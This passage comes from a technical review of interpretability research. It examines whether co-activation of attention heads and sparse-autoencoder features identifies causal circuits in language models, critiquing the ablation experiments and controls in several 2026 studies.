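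Guo and colleagues measure effects on the model's answer, but we can apply the same formula to a target feature. Suppose the source's activation is always 0 or 1, and that the target responds to it with slope $V$ where the target is active and not at all elsewhere. The first-order effect of ablating the source is then

$$-V\,P(i,j) = -V\,P(i)\,P(j)\,2^{\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)}$$

This is the ERA of Ameisen and colleagues with the sign reversed. The mean term is $-V\,P(i)\,P(j)$, and the covariance term is $2^{\mathrm{PMI}} - 1$ times as large, or about 96 times for a PMI of 6.6.

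Under these assumptions, PMI determines how far the covariance term outweighs the mean term, but the effect also depends on $V$, which can't be calculated from co-activation counts. If the source and target share an input but no path runs from source to target, $V$ and the effect are both zero, however high the PMI. The formula fails when a source switches its target off completely. The target doesn't respond to small changes while it is off, so the predicted effect is zero, even though ablating the source would switch the target on. The formula also omits the jumps that Li found at the TopK cutoff.

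## Experiments that ablate co-activating groups

Researchers can also use co-activation to choose a group of components to ablate together. If the model's output then gets worse, the group mattered. This is a less demanding test of co-activation than an edge-level comparison, because it doesn't require any particular connection inside the group to matter.

### Clustering attention heads

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, ran this kind of test on attention heads. Each attention layer of a transformer contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights for bringing in information from other positions. Xu used three small language models (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B) and two sets of 2,000 inputs, one of natural text and one of synthetic sequences that test induction, which is continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the input.

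For each input, Xu recorded every head's largest attention weight at one position. This measures how concentrated the head's attention is, but not what it attends to. A head counts as active when this weight is above the head's own median, so each head is active on half of the inputs. Differences in frequency therefore can't distort comparisons between pairs of heads the way they distort PMI between SAE features. Xu then fitted Ising couplings between all the heads and grouped them into clusters with strong internal couplings.

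Xu used head labels as well as the couplings to choose which cluster to test. The labels, from Xu's earlier work, describe what a head attends to, such as the first token, the previous token or its own position. Xu chose the number of clusters that best matched these labels, then picked the cluster with the best combination of size, isolation from other heads, and agreement among its labelled heads.

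Next came what Xu calls a closure test. Xu set the outputs of the chosen heads to zero and measured the change in three quantities:

- The loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token.
- The accuracy, or how often the correct token ranks first.
- The correct token's logit, which is its raw score before the model converts all the scores into probabilities.

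Xu repeated this with five random sets of the same number of heads. A cluster passes if removing it worsens all three quantities and worsens at least one clearly more than removing the random sets does.

### Four groups that passed

OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B are dense models, meaning that they use all their weights for every token. All four of their clusters passed:

| | OLMo, synthetic | Pythia, synthetic | OLMo, natural | Pythia, natural |
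|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the group | 5 | 25 | 10 | 9 |
| Layers | 0 | Seven, from 0 to 9 | 0 and 1 | 0 to 3 |
| Change in loss | +1.85 | +2.69 | +1.44 | +0.05 |
| Change in loss, random sets | +0.60 ± 0.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | −0.24 ± 0.15 |
| $z$ for loss | 1.83 | 2.05 | 36.4 | 1.95 |
| $z$ for accuracy | −1.97 | −1.16 | −50.6 | −9.9 |
| $z$ for the correct token's logit | −2.68 | −2.06 | −50.9 | −52.5 |

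The most compact group is OLMo's on synthetic inputs. Removing its five heads raised the loss from 9.47 to 11.33, slightly more than the increase of 1.78 from removing all 16 heads in the layer. But OLMo can barely do this task. It got 20 of the 2,000 inputs right before the five heads were removed and 5 afterwards, and a model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. The five heads clearly affect OLMo's output on these inputs, but this is weak evidence about how OLMo continues a pattern when it succeeds.

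Xu calls Pythia's synthetic result a weak pass. The group contains 25 of the 56 heads in its seven layers, and removing it did 72% of the damage that removing all 56 did.

On natural text, removing ten heads from OLMo cut its accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%. The $z$ of 36.4 is much larger than the others mostly because the five random sets all had nearly the same effect. Xu points out that the loss rose less than in OLMo's synthetic test.

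### Why the Pythia metrics disagree

On natural text, Pythia's loss rose by only 0.05 ($z = 1.95$), while the correct token's logit fell by 3.00 ($z = -52.5$). Xu takes this as a sign of redundancy, with later layers partly rebuilding what the ablated heads contributed and so preserving the overall prediction.

There is a simpler explanation. If $y_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $c$ is the correct token, then

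$$\text{loss} = \ln\Big(\sum_v e^{y_v}\Big) - y_c$$

The loss rose by only 0.05 while $y_c$ fell by 3.00, so the first term must have fallen by 2.95. That term depends mainly on the highest logits, and adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Nearly all of the drop in $y_c$ was therefore a shift shared with the correct token's main competitors. The correct token's log-probability fell by 0.05, not by 3.00 as Xu writes. The disagreement between the metrics is therefore not evidence that later layers rebuilt anything.

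Accuracy is better evidence of damage here, because a shift shared by all tokens can't change which one ranks first. Accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, a much larger drop than the random sets caused, so the group still passes.

Xu recommends the correct token's logit as the main indicator for closure tests. Subtracting the logits of competing tokens first would be safer. Even in OLMo's natural-text test, where all three metrics agree, about 70% of the 4.88-point drop in the correct token's logit was a shift shared with competing tokens.

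### A group whose removal lowered the loss

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. On natural text, its clusters barely matched Xu's labels. Xu measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The index was 0.006 for OLMoE, compared with 0.199 for OLMo and 0.350 for Pythia.

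Xu suspected that different heads co-activate depending on which experts are in use, and that pooling all the inputs hides this. So Xu split the inputs into four groups with similar expert use and clustered the heads separately in each. In the largest group, with 637 inputs, the index rose to 0.191. Across ten random splits, the best index averaged 0.085 with a standard deviation of 0.035, so the real split was 3.05 standard deviations above the random average.

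But removing a 22-head cluster found in those 637 inputs made the loss better:

| | The 637 inputs | The other 1,363 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before ablation | 4.20 | 7.65 |
| Change in loss | −0.65 | −1.25 |
| Change in loss, random sets | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −0.20 ± 0.07 |
| $z$ for loss | −5.6 | −12.9 |
| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | −1.7 | +1.2 |

Xu concludes that co-activation can be used to propose a circuit but not to confirm one, even when the statistical signal is real. The conclusion is sound, but this example is not a clear-cut case of it. The signal of 3.05 standard deviations measures how well the whole clustering matched the labels, and only 2 of the 22 heads in the tested cluster had a label, so the signal may have come mostly from other heads.

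A lower loss also doesn't necessarily mean better predictions. Accuracy barely changed, and a loss of 7.65 means the correct token typically had a probability of about 0.0005. Removing heads might make the model less confident, which lowers the loss wherever it is confidently wrong. That could also explain why removing the random sets lowered the loss on natural text in all three models.

A group that fails this test can still influence the output. Removing this group changed the loss far more than removing random heads did, so something these heads produce does reach the output. The group failed because a circuit in Xu's sense has to be useful, and its contribution wasn't. But information can flow from a component without improving the predictions.

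### What five random sets can rule out

If a cluster were no different from a random set of heads, it would still do more damage than all five random sets one time in six, so each pass on loss is weak evidence by itself. The $z$-scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because five values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. With a $t$-distribution that allows for this, the three $z$-scores near 2 correspond to one-sided $p$-values of about 0.07 to 0.09. The four passes are more convincing together, because all four clusters would do more damage than their five random sets by chance only about once in 1,300 times if the tests were independent.

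The clusters probably do differ from random heads, but perhaps because of where they are in the network. In both natural-text tests, the clusters come from the first few layers. Xu's general procedure draws the random heads from the entire model, and Xu mentions restricting them to the cluster's own layers only for the synthetic tests. All ten heads in the OLMo cluster are in the first two layers, while a random set of ten would have, on average, fewer than one head there. If early heads matter more in general, ablating almost any ten of them would do more damage than ablating the random sets.

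The labels are also a problem because they let Xu favour heads with a recognisable function, which may matter more whether or not they co-activate. This is a serious problem for OLMo's synthetic group, where all five heads have the same label (they attend to their own position). It matters much less for Pythia's natural-text group, where only one of the nine heads has a clear label. A good control for both problems would use heads with the same labels and layers as the cluster, but drawn from different clusters.

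Xu also ran closure tests on checkpoints from earlier in training to see whether the labels predict which heads matter. At one early Pythia checkpoint, the previous-token heads already attended very selectively to the previous token, but removing them lowered the loss. At one OLMo checkpoint, the first-token heads didn't yet favour the first token, but removing them reduced accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than removing random heads did. The loss hardly differed from the controls ($z = 0.4$), so only the accuracy result suggests that these heads mattered.

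### Features that follow one word

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) grouped SAE features across layers and used the groups to change a model's answers. They worked mainly with Google's language model Gemma 2 2B and public SAEs with 16,384 features per layer.

They built a separate network of features for each prompt. A typical prompt gives the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia and ends with "The capital city of China is". For each layer, they kept the features that were among the five most active at any token. They connected two features in adjacent layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the tokens of the prompt. They then removed features that were active at more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, and treated each connected set of the remaining features as a component.

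Most components had little effect on the model's predictions when ablated, but two or three per prompt usually had a much larger effect. Deng and colleagues identified each of these with a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital of". They steered the model by ablating the component for a concept or relation in the question and amplifying the component for a different one. When they asked for China's main language, ablated the China component and amplified the Nigeria component, the model's top answer was "English", with a probability of 71%.

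The table gives the share of attempts in which the model produced the intended new answer:

| | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Country facts, one feature each | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

These results show that the components can control the model's answers, at least for facts and translations, but not that they are effective because of co-activation. The prompt about China has only about 30 tokens. If two features are active only at the token "China", their correlation is exactly 1, whatever their activations are and whether or not one affects the other. If each is active at only one token and the tokens differ, the correlation is about −0.03. For features this specific, a correlation above 0.9 across one short prompt shows little more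 than that both respond to the same word.

The China component may therefore be mostly a list of features that respond to "China". If so, ablating them would unsurprisingly remove the model's information about which country the question concerns. To separate co-activation from relevance to the prompt, Deng and colleagues would need to steer with equally large sets of features that are active at the same word but that the correlation rule leaves out. They could also select every rare feature active at that word, without computing any correlations. If this worked equally well, the co-activation network would have contributed nothing to the choice of features.

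Their comparison with single features doesn't address this. For each concept and relation, they also steered with only the feature whose ablation had the largest effect. This was less successful than steering with whole components, which suggests that several features carry the concept. But a group of relevant features would probably do better than one feature however the researchers had grouped them. Steering with one feature also achieved most of the success of steering with whole components.

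Deng and colleagues also made some choices that could inflate the success rates. For country facts, they selected components partly by ablating them and checking whether the answer changed in the expected way. For the other tasks, they combined several components that seemed relevant. They then chose the amplification strength that gave the highest success rate. Doubling that strength reduced success at changing the word to translate from 75% to 51%. In their favour, they tested steering on prompts worded differently from those used to find the components, and got similar results for country facts with a larger model, Gemma 2 9B.

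The components are also fairly specific to their tasks, apart from those for verbs. Ablating country components left accuracy at 100% on verb questions and 93% on translation, but ablating verb components lowered accuracy on country facts to 73%.

### Controls with similar activity

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used stronger controls in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They studied features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that might help the model follow instructions or patterns in the prompt. Their four tasks were copying a word from an earlier sequence, assigning labels to sets of words, applying made-up rules, and translating words. They repeated the experiment with three types of SAE.

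For each task, they selected features by activation frequency rather than from a co-activation network. A selected feature had to be active at the final token in at least 90% of all examples, and in at least 90% of the examples for nearly every prompt variant. This gave between 4 and 78 features per task and SAE. They ablated each set at the final token, keeping the SAE's reconstruction error in place, and measured accuracy on questions that the model normally gets right. For comparison, they ablated 20 other sets of the same size, made up of features with similar activation frequency and strength.

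Ablating the selected features reduced accuracy more than ablating the matched sets in all 12 combinations of task and SAE. For the labelling task, ablating nine selected TopK features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating the matched sets reduced it to 93.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0. The difference was smallest for copying with a ReLU SAE, where accuracy fell to 95.7% when the selected features were ablated and to 98.3% when the matched sets were.

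This rules out the explanation that removing any equally active features would do the same damage. The matching is probably not exact, though. The selection rule takes nearly every feature active in at least 90% of a task's examples, so if Hoang and colleagues measured frequency on those examples, most of the control features must be active somewhat less often. That difference seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 18.4% and 93.6%.

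PMI would not have found these features, because its ceiling is only about 0.15 for a feature that is active in 90% of examples.

Hoang and colleagues also removed the selected features one at a time and compared how the model's logits changed across prompts. Only 3 of the 239 features changed the logits in a consistent direction. Inconsistent changes make sense for a feature that helps with copying, because removing it should affect a different word in each prompt. Maps of causal edges that average over inputs, like Kendiukhov's, could easily miss such a feature.

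### Matching directions that never activate

Some researchers judge an SAE by the directions of its features, counting a concept in the network as recovered if a feature points in nearly the same direction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether such matches hold under intervention. Like co-activation, similarity of direction is a correlational measure, but it doesn't measure when features are active.

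Bal trained a toy network that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions. The network learned to represent only 22 of them. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 features on the network's activations, including a good one with $k = 4$ and a deliberately degraded one with $k = 13$. Inputs contain only 1.6 of the 32 known features on average, so the second SAE keeps far more features active than necessary.

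Bal matched each of the 22 known features to the SAE feature with the highest absolute cosine similarity. Bal then presented each known feature alone, ablated its match, and divided the drop in that feature's output by the average change in the other outputs. The median of this ratio, which Bal calls specificity, was 168.8 for the good SAE and zero for the degraded one.

In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matches never activated when the known feature was present, so ablating them did nothing, and Bal calls them causally inert. Across both SAEs, the correlation between cosine similarity and the logarithm of specificity was 0.657. Better matches tended to have more specific effects, but similarity explained less than half of the variation in log specificity.

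The abstract says the 17 features passed a standard recovery threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.90, but this seems to be a mistake. Bal reports that SAEs with $k = 13$ recovered only 11% of the 22 features at that threshold, or two or three of them, and names only one inert match that passed it. Most of the 17 were probably poor matches to begin with.

A later rerun gives a better estimate. In the degraded SAE, 18 matches met the threshold and 3 of them were inert. In the good SAE, all 22 met it and 2 were inert, with similarities above 0.999. All five matches were inert because the toy network had stored pairs of features as opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had learned one feature for each line. An SAE feature can only have a positive activation, so it responds to only one member of the pair. Requiring the directions to have the same sign would have excluded all five.

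The result is only a limited warning about co-activation, because Bal found the inert matches using a co-activation statistic, namely how often the SAE feature was active when the known feature was present. PMI would therefore have rejected every inert match that cosine similarity accepted.

In a small follow-up on GPT-2, Bal tried to match 83 concepts. Only seven passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those was inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often matches are inert.

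### From a group to its edges

Hoang and colleagues have the best evidence that a particular group of features matters, and Xu has some evidence that co-activation can help find such groups. Neither result shows that information flows between the members of a group.

Information can't flow between the heads in Xu's most compact group. All five are in layer 0 and work in parallel, so none receives another's output. All ten pairs have positive couplings, so a graph that treated these couplings as information flow would contain ten false edges. The features that Hoang and colleagues ablated are also in a single layer, and at a single token. Both groups could pass an ablation test because each member contributes to the output separately.

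The components that Deng and colleagues found span several layers, with edges from each layer to the next. But ablating a whole component sets both ends of every edge to zero, so the result doesn't depend on whether the edges are real. Suppose feature A in layer 5 and feature B in layer 6 together raise the logit of the correct answer by 10. Ablating both lowers the logit by 10 whether they form a chain, where the model computes B from A and only B affects the answer, or lie on separate paths, where the model computes both from the word "China" and each adds 5.

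| | Chain | Separate paths |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A and B: contribution to the logit | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate only A: activation of B | 0 | Unchanged |
| Ablate only A: contribution to the logit | 0 | 5 |

Ablating the group has the same result in both cases. To tell them apart, we have to ablate A alone and measure B, not just the answer, because A could also affect the answer directly.

Deng and colleagues ablated the features of some components one at a time, but they measured only the change in the model's output. They could repeat those ablations and record the activations in the next layer. If the edges mark information flow, ablating a feature should reduce activation more in the features it connects to than in other features that are equally active at the same word.
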